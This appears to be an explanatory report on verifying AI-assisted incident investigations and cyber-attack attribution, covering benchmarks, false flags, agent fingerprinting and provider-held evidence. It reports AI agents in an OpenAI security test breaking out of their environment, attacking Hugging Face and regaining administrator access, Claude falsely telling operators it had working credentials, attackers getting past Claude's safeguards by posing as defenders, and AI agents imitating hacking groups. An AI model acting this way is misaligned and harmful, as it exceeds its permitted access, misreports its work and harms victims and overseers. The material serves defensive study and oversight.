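| The thief signed in at 03:12 | Sign-in record | The record supports a login to the clerk's account, but doesn't identify the person |
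| The thief created the forwarding rule at 03:19 | Mail record | The mail server's current settings confirm the rule |
| The rule forwarded 14 invoices | Fourteen mail records | A recount finds 41, because the AI read only the first part of the log |
| The thief opened no other mailbox | None | Unknown, because the firm keeps records for shared mailboxes for only one day |

The first claim treats an account as a person, a common mistake in summaries. No single record can support the fourth claim. The analyst would need complete records for every mailbox and a search of them that found no access by the thief.

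Ordinary code should recompute every count and date, because it gives the same answer each time and a colleague can inspect it, but the people who write it must still decide what to count. METR reports a total of more than 70,000 messages and files, while a second dataset that its agents built held about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. The investigators think the larger figure includes duplicates and messages that agents tried and failed to post. AI also wrote much of the counting code, and the investigators were not fully confident that the code matched their design. The Paris analyst can reduce this risk by counting 50 records by hand and comparing the result with the program's count for the same records.

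Next, a model from an unrelated developer reads the same records and answers the same questions, without seeing the first account. Hugging Face already had an open-weight model running for its own analysis, and a firm in that position could use that model for this step. The analyst compares the two lists of claims and checks every difference against the records. Agreement is only limited evidence that a claim is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. If the attacker was an AI, or left written explanations, it may help to give the second model only the record of the attacker's actions, so that it can't repeat the attacker's excuses.

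The analyst also needs to look at records the AI did not select. A simple search finds, say, 2,000 records that involve the stolen account or the Singapore address. The analyst draws 100 at random and checks whether the AI's account of the attack explains each one. If it explains all 100, it could still omit about 3 per cent of the 2,000, or 60 records. One of those might show a new password that lets the thief back in. The analyst should therefore read every record of a new account, key or mail rule, however the AI rated it.

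Some judgements are difficult even when the records are available. Hugging Face says its analysis agents helped separate genuine damage from decoy activity, but no single record marks an action as a decoy. A person needs to see why the AI dismissed an action, and should treat the action as real until another source shows that it had no effect.

The report should mention missing data next to the conclusion it weakens, so that a manager will see it. "We found no access to other mailboxes, and we have no records for shared ones before Sunday" is more useful than a confident summary with a list of limitations at the end. If the account of the attack changes later, the firm should keep the earlier version and note which record caused the change.

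The checks would take one analyst about ten hours: two for the 40 claims, a little over three for the random sample, about three for some 60 high-risk records, and the rest for the recount and the second model. The firm should lock the account and remove the forwarding rule without waiting for the checks, since it can reverse both steps, but it should finish the checks before telling customers which invoices the thief saw.

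The firm can also measure the AI's error rate before a real attack by staging one in which the controller keeps a private log of each step. If the log has 30 steps and the AI's account includes 27 of them plus 2 that never happened, the AI has omitted three steps and invented two. The team can then run the checking procedure and see whether the analyst finds all five errors.

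## Testing an AI's answer to who carried out an attack

Suppose the Paris firm gives its AI the checked account of the invoice theft and asks who did it. The AI names group A, a gang known for invoice fraud, and gives three paragraphs of reasons. Before anyone repeats the name to an insurer or the police, the firm needs to find out which question the AI answered and which evidence the answer depends on.

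### Five different questions

"Who did it?" may mean which machine the attack came from, in this case the rented server behind the Singapore address. The firm may instead want to know the *operator*, the person or team that controlled the server that night. The hosting company may know who paid for the server, but that customer could have used a stolen card or given someone else access.

A *group*, such as group A, is usually a label for a set of attacks that analysts believe the same people carried out. Security companies draw the boundaries differently and choose their own names, so what one company calls APT28, another calls Fancy Bear. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and usually state-linked attacker.) The group may have a *sponsor*, such as a state that ordered the attack. If the attacker used an AI agent, investigators may also try to identify the AI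 system, which includes both the model and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

An attribution can answer one of these questions correctly and another incorrectly. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) studies an attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Investigators eventually attributed it to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but some indicators also fitted the GRU's Unit 74455. An analyst who confused the two units would have named the right sponsor but the wrong group.

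In the July intrusion, Hugging Face could not have identified who was running GPT-5.6 Sol just by recognising the model, because OpenAI's customers use it too. Nobody had ordered the attack, so there was no sponsor to find. An AI's report should therefore address separately which model carried out an attack, who was running it and whether anyone ordered it, with evidence and a level of confidence for each answer.

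### What an attacker can copy

| Evidence | What it may help to identify | How easily an attacker can copy or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as addresses and domain names | The machine, and sometimes the operator | Easily, by renting or breaking into a server that another group has used |
| Code | The toolmaker, or groups that share tools | Easily if the code is public or has leaked; less easily if it is private |
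| Methods | The group | Fairly easily, since published reports describe them in detail |
| Timing | The operator's time zone | Easily, by working odd hours or leaving an AI agent to run overnight |
| Language | The operator or toolmaker | Easily, with a translation tool |
| Motive | The sponsor | Partly, by choosing misleading targets; several groups may also want the same thing |
| Outside intelligence, such as payment records, informants and intercepted messages | The operator, group or sponsor | With difficulty, but outsiders can seldom check it |

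The malware Olympic Destroyer is a well-known example of a false flag in code. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, it disrupted the organisers' wireless network and ticketing website. Parts of it resembled earlier malware from several groups, and researchers publicly pointed to links with North Korea, China and Russia. The North Korean link looked especially strong. Many Windows programs contain a *Rich header*, a little-known record of the tools used to build them, and the header in one component exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

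Researchers at Kaspersky found that the header described a much older version of Microsoft's programming tools than the one that had produced the code, so the attackers had evidently copied the header from Lazarus malware. An AI that matched headers without checking them against the rest of the file would have wrongly named North Korea, even though the match gave good reason to do so.

Kaspersky's discovery ruled out a suspect but did not identify the culprit. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 over this and other attacks. Unlike a security company studying the malware, prosecutors can demand records from email and hosting companies.

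Attackers used to need a lot of skill to copy another group. IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* quotes three people who work for companies that sell security products. Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security, says AI can help attackers imitate another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure, and change their own tools quickly. Tim Chang of Thales says AI has also made defenders better at examining traffic and finding patterns in it. Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks expects that analysts may need new attribution methods.

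*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI can imitate known hacking groups. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 were given the profiles of five state-linked groups from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them. Each agent played one group and attacked a simulated network defended by an AI. All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques in each attack appeared in the assigned group's profile. The ten attacks on a simulated military network all failed or stalled.

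Balassone and colleagues conclude that such attacks could plausibly pass for the real groups' work. The 55 to 80 per cent figure supports this less than it may seem to, because many groups share common techniques. To mislead a careful analyst, an attack would have to match the imitated group better than it matched the others. In 8 of the 10 successful attacks, the agents also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing computers, and used it to control the network. None of the group profiles included this tactic. An analyst who saw it in attacks that appeared to come from five unrelated groups might suspect that one AI system was behind them all. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity.

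The experiment does show that a published list of techniques is enough to produce a partial imitation. A match with such a list should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of who carried out an attack than it was when imitation took a skilled team.

### Identifying the AI system

An attacking agent leaves traces of its own. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that draw out revealing behaviour by offering an attacker something valuable, such as login credentials. To get the credentials, the agent has to name its model, write text such as a record explaining a change to the system, and wait for a deliberately slow reply.

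If the agent gives a believable model name, the method accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. Models differ in their wording, organisation and choice of details, even when they write the same kind of record.

Other clues identify the harness. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so an agent that receives a password from the decoy and then tries to log in with a row of asterisks is probably using one of them. How long an agent waits before abandoning a slow request is another clue.

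The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. In a separate experiment, it picked the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

These results depend on the right model being among the candidates. The comparison of writing always returns the closest known model, so it could identify the wrong one if an attacker used a model outside the fifteen candidates. Attackers may also learn to avoid the decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised 97 per cent of decoys when given a list of signs to look for, compared with 19 per cent without the list.

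*The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025) gives more pessimistic estimates: the number of possible source models doubles about every six months, and tracing one year of AI-generated output in the United States would take 200 years of supercomputing. The tracing estimate matters little here, because a defender has only one attack to trace and can begin with the most capable models. The doubling matters more, because at that rate 15 candidates would become 240 in two years.

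Even a correct answer identifies only the software. Finding the customer behind it usually requires the provider's private logs.

### How often language models name the right group

In the usual test, a model reads a published report with the attacker's name removed and has to supply the name. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined two such tests, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. The table gives their results for three of the ten models they tested.

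| Model | CTI-Bench, strict | CTI-Bench, plausible answers count | AthenaBench | CTI-Bench, common method | AthenaBench, common method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% | 82% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% | 38% | 18% |

The first two columns show strict and lenient scores for the same answers. Strict scoring accepts only the group in the answer key, while lenient scoring also accepts related groups. For a report on a phishing campaign that used a file about Indian Army recruitment, Llama 3.3 named Transparent Tribe, but the answer key listed SideCopy. This answer was wrong under strict scoring but accepted under lenient scoring because the groups are related. A related group may be close enough for choosing defences, but not for making a public accusation.

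AthenaBench has different questions and its own scoring. To separate the effects of the two, Berriche and colleagues scored both tests by the same method, which accepts different names for the same group but not related groups. GPT-5.4 scored 70 per cent on one test and 30 per cent on the other, so most of the gap comes from the questions. A vendor that advertises 86 per cent could be using the easier questions and the more generous scoring. CTI-Bench has only 50 attribution questions, so the strict score of 74 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 84 per cent.

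Some tests also count an answer as correct if any of the model's top few guesses is right. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, built a system that searches 2,199 earlier threat reports before it names a group, and tested it on 30 other reports. With GPT-4o making the final decision, the system's first choice was the right group for 63 per cent of the reports, and one of its first two choices was right for 73 per cent. For the country behind the attack, the figures were 87 and 93 per cent.

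Rani and Shukla also used best-of-three scoring, which counts a case as solved if any of three attempts is right. A tool with an independent 40 per cent chance of being right on each attempt would score 78 per cent under this method, but an analyst with three conflicting answers still wouldn't know which one to believe. If a test also allows two choices per attempt, the tool can give up to six different names for a case and be marked correct if one of them is right.

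AURA sometimes named the wrong group from the right country. It attributed an attack by APT28 to APT29, both Russian groups, and one by Lazarus to Kimsuky, both North Korean. Such mistakes help explain why it identified countries more accurately than groups. Readers can't tell from its explanations which answers are wrong. In the APT28 case, it gave a sensible account of why the targets and techniques suited APT29. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave AURA's explanations an average of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency, but that score doesn't measure whether the conclusions are correct.

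An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports and on profiles of the groups in them. Given a group's name and description, the models got its country wrong in 22 to 30 per cent of cases. GPT-4o's confidence in its answers about countries differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Adding worked examples to the prompt widened the gap to 38 points.

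Mezzi and colleagues also repeated each question ten times. The scores varied, but the 90 per cent range they report was never wider than about 6 percentage points. An overall score can hide more serious inconsistency, because one answer may change from right to wrong while another changes from wrong to right. A SOC investigating one attack needs to know whether the answer for that attack stays the same when the question is repeated.

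Newer models do better on some of this work. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 chose from lists of candidates and picked the right attacker in 89 per cent of cases and the right campaign in 71 per cent. It was weaker at detecting false flags, with an F1 score of 0.68. A model would get that score if it caught 68 per cent of false flags and 68 per cent of its warnings were right. Reused indicators caused some of the errors the researchers found. In one example, an AI agent blamed the malware QakBot for traffic that came from another program, IcedID, because the indicators looked similar.

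### Why a published case is easier than a new one

The answer may have been in a model's training data. Even with the attacker's name removed, a report can contain a distinctive file name or an unusual target that other texts link to that attacker. Rani and Shukla reduced this problem by testing on reports published after the models' training data ended and by switching off web search. But their test cases still included malware names, and a name such as Crimson RAT, a program long associated with APT36, makes the attacker much easier to identify.

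A published report also contains less irrelevant detail than the evidence in a new investigation. Analysts have usually decided who was responsible before they write the report, so they choose the details that support their conclusion and leave out many that turned out not to help. The Paris firm's AI has to work from the whole weekend's records, most of which have nothing to do with the thief. If a report names the wrong attacker, a benchmark based on it will reward a model for repeating the mistake.

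Adamov and Carlsson found that ChatGPT pointed more clearly to Unit 29155 when they gave it more intelligence or trained it further, but they ran this test after other investigators had established the answer. The result shows that a model can use good intelligence, but not that it could have identified the unit in January 2022.

In a new case, the true attacker may also be missing from every list of known groups. A benchmark question nearly always has a known group as its answer, so answering "unknown" doesn't improve a model's score. The thief in the Paris case could be a first-time criminal whom no report describes. A model that must choose from 150 known groups would then be wrong whichever it chose.

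### How much one clue should change the answer

Suppose the strongest clue against group A is the name of the forwarding rule, an odd string of dots. Before considering it, the firm puts the odds that A was responsible at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The string appears in 80 per cent of A's attacks and 4 per cent of similar attacks by others. *Bayes' rule* combines these figures:

New odds = earlier odds × (how often the clue appears in A's attacks ÷ how often it appears in others')

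The clue is 20 times as common in A's attacks (0.80 ÷ 0.04), so the odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. The probability that A was responsible rises from 20 to 83 per cent.

Now suppose a security company has published the string and other criminals have begun to copy it, so that it appears in 40 per cent of their attacks. It is then only twice as common in A's attacks, and the odds become 2 to 4. The probability is 33 per cent, and someone else is more likely to be responsible. Counting 100 similar attacks gives the same results:

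| | Attacks with the clue, by A | Attacks with the clue, by others | Probability that A was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little imitation | 16 of 20 | About 3 of 80 | 83% |
| Widespread imitation | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 33% |

The firm won't know exactly how common imitation is, but it can work out how common it would have to be to change the firm's conclusion. If the string appears in more than 20 per cent of other criminals' attacks, the probability that A is responsible is below 50 per cent.

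Suppose a second AI tool also names group A, and both tools cite the same report about the string. The second answer adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 83 per cent, or at 33 per cent if imitation is widespread. If the firm mistakenly counted that answer as a new clue of equal strength, it would multiply the odds by 20 again and reach 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. Two different reports can also share an origin, so the firm should trace each citation back to whoever first observed the clue. Different models can also make the same mistakes without sharing a report.

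A clue from a separate source is much more useful. Suppose the hosting company's records show that the Singapore server's customer used a payment account that investigators have linked to A. If such a link appears in 30 per cent of A's attacks and 1 per cent of other attackers', finding it multiplies the odds that A was responsible by 30. Even if many attackers copy the string, the odds rise from 1:2 to 15:1, a probability of about 94 per cent. This assumes that the two clues are independent. If someone who copied the string had also broken into A's payment account, the second clue would add much less.

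### Removing and swapping clues

The firm can find out which clues the AI depends on by changing them one at a time. An analyst prepares several versions of the case file, replacing each removed clue with a neutral value so that the gap doesn't attract attention. The AI receives each version in a new session, without web search, and may answer "unknown". Because answers vary, the analyst runs each version ten times. Here are invented results:

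| Version of the case file | Names group A | Names group B | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the Singapore address | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the rule's name | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| With a rule name that group B uses | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Without any clue to a particular group | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The AI's answer depends almost entirely on the rule's name. Removing the name cuts the number of runs that name A from 9 to 3, a difference that chance would produce about once in 50 such tests. Replacing it makes the AI blame B just as readily. The three paragraphs of reasons may mention the address and the login time, but those details hardly affect the answer. Anyone who has read the report about the string can copy it, so the firm should treat the AI's answer as weak evidence.

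In the last version, no evidence points to A, yet the AI still names A in two runs. It may be guessing a well-known gang because the crime is invoice fraud. If it had named A in most of those runs, the analyst would suspect that it had recognised the case from its training data or had a strong bias towards A.

An AI's answer can stay the same when any single clue is removed and still be wrong, because the attacker may have planted several. The analyst should also remove all the easily copied clues together and see whether the remaining evidence supports the same answer. This test can't show whether a clue is genuine, so the analyst has to check that by comparing the clue with other evidence, as Kaspersky did with the Rich header.

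The option to answer "unknown" needs to be tested separately. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a method that uses separate classifiers for each group and names no group when none of them finds enough evidence. In one experiment, the researchers removed each group in turn from the training data, then included its malware in the test, where the correct response to that malware was to name no group.

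A customer can't remove a group from a hosted model's training, but it can use unpublished cases in which the attacker belonged to no known group. Suppose an incident-response company has 60 unpublished cases that it solved with strong outside evidence. In 40, the attacker is on the AI's list of candidates, and in 20 it isn't. The company runs the cases twice, with these invented results:

| | Right name | Wrong name | "Unknown" | Share of names that are right |
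|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must choose a name | 30 | 30 | Not allowed | 50% |
| AI may answer "unknown" | 28 | 15 | 17 | 65% |

Letting the AI answer "unknown" prevents 15 false accusations but loses two correct answers. The AI still names the wrong group 15 times, including 8 cases where the attacker wasn't on the list, so investigators should still treat its answer as a lead. The company should report results for listed and unlisted attackers separately, because an AI that identifies listed groups well may still blame one of them for an unlisted group's attack.

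The Paris firm could then tell its insurer that the login came from a rented server in Singapore, that the forwarding rule resembles group A's but is easy to copy, and that the operator is unknown. It should add that the hosting company's payment records could change this answer. It should also ask the police to request those records before the host deletes them.

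## Checking an attribution when one company holds the evidence

If the thief in the Paris case used an AI agent to search the clerk's mailbox, the AI provider holds records the firm has never seen. The firm sees only the effects of the attack, such as which messages someone opened, when, and from which address. The provider may have the customer's name and payment details, the instruction to look for invoices, the model's reasoning and every command it issued. These records can link an attack to an account and a particular model, which a victim's logs rarely can.

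A provider can see only the use of its own models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no provider records, and one who switches between providers leaves only part of the evidence with each. Account records also may not identify the attacker. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using AI models and ran up a substantial bill. The provider's records of that activity would presumably have listed METR as the customer.

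The provider also decides how much of the evidence anyone else can examine. Anthropic and OpenAI have each attributed a major attack largely from their own records, but one attribution had much more outside support than the other.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few succeeded. The attackers had told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Over ten days, the company closed the accounts it found and informed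 the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

Anthropic called the attacker GTG-1002 and described it as a Chinese state-sponsored group. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic makes this assessment "with high confidence". In the full report, it states the link to China as fact. Anthropic doesn't explain in either document how it reached that conclusion.

The full report contains evidence about the attackers' methods, including the stages of an attack, the division of work between people and AI, and the rate of requests. This supports the claim that an AI did most of the work, but it doesn't identify the people giving the instructions. The attackers relied mainly on publicly available tools, which many groups use. Anthropic was well placed to say which model carried out the attack and which accounts controlled it. Showing that a state was behind those accounts would have required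 other evidence, such as payment records or government intelligence, and Anthropic didn't say whether it had any.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not disclose how it learned of the attack, how it identified the hackers or who the targets were.

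Outsiders also had no way to check the figures. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The number of successful break-ins is even harder to establish from a provider's records, because Claude sometimes told its operators it had obtained working credentials when it hadn't. The best way to check that number would be to use the victims' own logs. Anthropic says its investigation confirmed the successful cases, but doesn't describe how.

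Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star. China would probably have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is weak evidence, but the complaint about missing evidence was fair.

Later sources add little evidence. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so outsiders had no earlier reports to compare it with. MITRE's catalogue describes the campaign more cautiously as "likely China nexus", but the entry uses Anthropic's label for the group and includes no separate evidence of who was responsible. None of these accounts cites a victim or government that reached the same conclusion from its own records.

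Anthropic has since given more detail in at least one case. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company says its attribution of another attacker, GTG-20006, is consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence. It also describes one operator as a Russian speaker and gives the person's online name, which other investigators can search for. But the match with public reports may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic's analysts may have started from those reports.

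### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its package server. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face. Investigators traced the activity to a storage account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. When OpenAI passed these on, the two companies found three matches:

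- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the intrusion.
- The name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account had appeared there too.

The first match could have been a coincidence, because two attackers can steal the same credentials. The server name could in principle have been a false flag. It is much less likely that an unrelated attacker used the same stolen credentials, OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them, so it can't have chosen them to fit OpenAI's version of events.

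In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not explain that Hugging Face's answers had helped connect the activity to the intrusion.

Other companies have confirmed smaller parts of the story. The agents attacked from a *sandbox* (a machine for running untrusted code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as confirming that the agent used it. By the time Hugging Face published its detailed timeline, JFrog, which makes the package server, had credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. This shows that the flaws existed, but not that the agents escaped through one of them.

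| OpenAI's claim | Do Hugging Face's records support it? | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents carried out the attack | Yes | METR and Redwood read the agents' transcripts |
| They broke in through Hugging Face's dataset processing | Yes | The same transcripts |
| They worked from an outside sandbox | Yes, Hugging Face recovered logs from it | Modal's confirmation |
| They were taking a security test | Yes, the recovered logs include test submissions | The same transcripts |
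| They escaped through OpenAI's package server | No, Hugging Face relies on OpenAI for this | JFrog confirms the vulnerabilities, not their use |
| The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | No | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied |

Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure is especially useful for checking the first two claims because the company wrote it before it knew who was responsible. The company's later timeline, which Schneier summarises, is more detailed but less independent because OpenAI contributed to it.

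OpenAI had little reason to accuse itself falsely, so its admission is credible. It had more reason to limit the damage to its products. On 28 July it said no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on 19 July agents using another internal model had regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, although OpenAI says it was a distinct model with different later training. The two statements are compatible, because this activity wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders can't use Hugging Face's records to check how OpenAI distinguished the models.

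### What METR and Redwood could examine

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR, OpenAI set the period to investigate as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July.

The seven agreed questions covered:

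1. which models took part;
2. what instructions they received;
3. what they did, and in what order;
4. how they reasoned;
5. whether they concealed their actions;
6. whether they worked together;
7. whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's own investigation. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it.

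The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the unreleased model that had done most of the work because, OpenAI told them, it had blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, and it limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The authors also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI. Redwood's and METR's copies of the report both begin with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

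METR had worked under somewhat different terms for an earlier study of AI companies' internal models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

Critics argue that the July inquiry wasn't independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered, supplied the records and could cut the text, and the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to gain access again. The critics say this let OpenAI take credit for outside scrutiny while keeping the most damaging questions out of scope. They also object that the team was small and relied on an OpenAI model, whose errors the investigators reported.

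The investigators reply that early access was very valuable. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate, and had no part in paying them beyond the free model credits. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

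The critics are right that this falls short of an independent inquiry, but the access produced evidence that OpenAI's own report could not have provided. The investigators read the agents' reasoning, questioned whether the data was complete and disagreed with Hugging Face about the motive. Their work is less useful for identifying the models, because they had to rely on OpenAI's labels for the transcripts and couldn't run the unreleased model to compare its writing with the transcripts.

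### Ways to check a provider's account

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published indicators | Whether other organisations saw the same activity | Attackers can copy indicators or stop using them |
| Confidential review by several examiners | Whether the evidence supports the provider's reasoning | The provider may choose what they see |
| Matching different parties' records | Whether an account or model took part in a particular attack | The match may not identify the person responsible |
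| Government finding | Who operated or sponsored an attack, using evidence companies can't obtain | Outsiders may have to trust secret evidence |
| Standing investigative body | All of these, by comparing evidence from many sources | It needs access, money and freedom from those it investigates |

Confidential review works best when the examiners receive the same records separately and write down their conclusions before talking to each other. METR and Redwood worked as one team, so their shared conclusion counts as one examination. OpenAI also used the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Examiners who work separately can still make the same mistake if the provider gives them all records that leave out the same evidence.

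Comparing records from both sides avoids some of this dependence. Suppose an AI provider suspects that one of its accounts was used to attack the Paris firm. The provider has the times of 12 commands that opened messages, and the firm has a log of 60 mailbox actions in the same hour. Each side adds a random string to its list and sends the other a hash of the result. When they later exchange the lists and strings, each side can use the hash it received to check whether the other has changed anything.

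The team counts a match when a command falls within two seconds of a mailbox action. Each action covers five seconds, so 60 actions cover at most 300 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, and a random command would match about one time in 12. Three or more matches out of 12 would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, but 11 or more would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. Real activity comes in bursts, which makes coincidences more likely, so the team should also shift the provider's times by several random amounts and see how many matches remain. Even if all 12 commands matched, that would show only that the account took part, not who controlled it.

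Governments can demand account records and may have intercepted messages, but their findings aren't always independent of the company's evidence. La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused four Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called such accusations unfounded. This dispute was about copying models, not a network intrusion, but here too, the agencies' agreement with the American companies would add less than it seems to if the agencies relied mainly on those companies' logs. A government also has its own interests when it accuses a rival.

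### Proposals for independent investigators

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a study that Microsoft commissioned from the policy research institute RAND, proposes a permanent international consortium of technical experts, academics and companies to investigate major attacks with the victims' cooperation. It would publish its methods, evidence and level of confidence. It would exclude government representatives so that its findings would not look like one state's accusation against another. But it would have no power to make an AI provider hand over its logs.

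METR's July 2026 proposal deals with a different problem, which is finding out why an AI agent caused harm once its developer is known. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. OpenAI's terms met only part of what METR had asked for:

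| METR's proposal | The July inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main model wasn't |
| Read complete transcripts or recreate the environment | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI |

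METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their data to find out which parts caused the behaviour. It accepts that a quicker, narrower inquiry can establish basic facts first.

A permanent investigator could combine RAND's independence with METR's access, but it would need legal powers. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reviewed a theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, its repeated questions led Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how the attackers had obtained a key. But the board couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

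### Secrecy, privacy and sources

AI companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Full transcripts can reveal how a model works, and account records can contain other people's conversations. Publishing an indicator may show an attacker how the company detected the attack. Intelligence agencies may also need to withhold evidence, for example to protect an informant.

Sharing evidence with examiners also makes them targets for attackers. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data, and METR responded by spending more on security. Examiners can reduce this risk by working on the provider's premises, as they did at OpenAI, though this gives the provider more control over their work.

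Two sides can hash private details before comparing them, but this protects only details that are hard to guess, such as long random passwords. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test every IPv4 address in under five seconds. To compare addresses privately, the two sides need a trusted examiner or a cryptographic method that reveals only the matches.

Despite these concerns, a company can still describe the type of evidence it has. Anthropic could have said whether its link between GTG-1002 and China came from payment records, connection addresses, a government or a comparison of methods. It could also have shown the evidence to two outside examiners and published how confident they were. Even a short account of what it had to withhold would have helped readers judge the claim.

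### A checklist for corroboration

Each part of an attribution needs its own grade.

| Grade | Evidence available | Example | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One party asserts it | A Chinese state sponsor behind GTG-1002 | A lead for further investigation |
| 2 | One party publishes details that others can test | The Russian-speaking operator in GTG-20006 | Searching other records |
| 3 | Outsiders examine evidence that the party supplied | The two models in the Hugging Face attack | A qualified finding, with the terms of access |
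| 4 | Another party's records match part of the claim | OpenAI's tests as the source of that attack | Telling insurers and affected customers |
| 5 | Separate parties reached it from separate evidence | AI agents as the attackers of Hugging Face | A firm conclusion, if the evidence is good |

To assign a grade, an investigator should ask who first collected each piece of evidence, who selected it for others, and whether anyone involved already knew the expected answer. Ten news reports based on one company's statement still count as grade 1. The grades measure only independence, so a grade 1 claim may be correct, and two separate investigations can both be wrong if an attacker has misled them.

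Suppose the AI provider tells the Paris firm that a member of group A used its model to steal the invoices. Eleven of the provider's 12 command times match the mailbox log, so the claim that the account was used in the theft gets grade 4. If the provider gives no evidence that the customer belongs to group A, that claim stays at grade 1, and so does the full accusation. The hosting company's payment records could raise the grade if the police obtain them directly and trace them to the same person without using the provider's answer.
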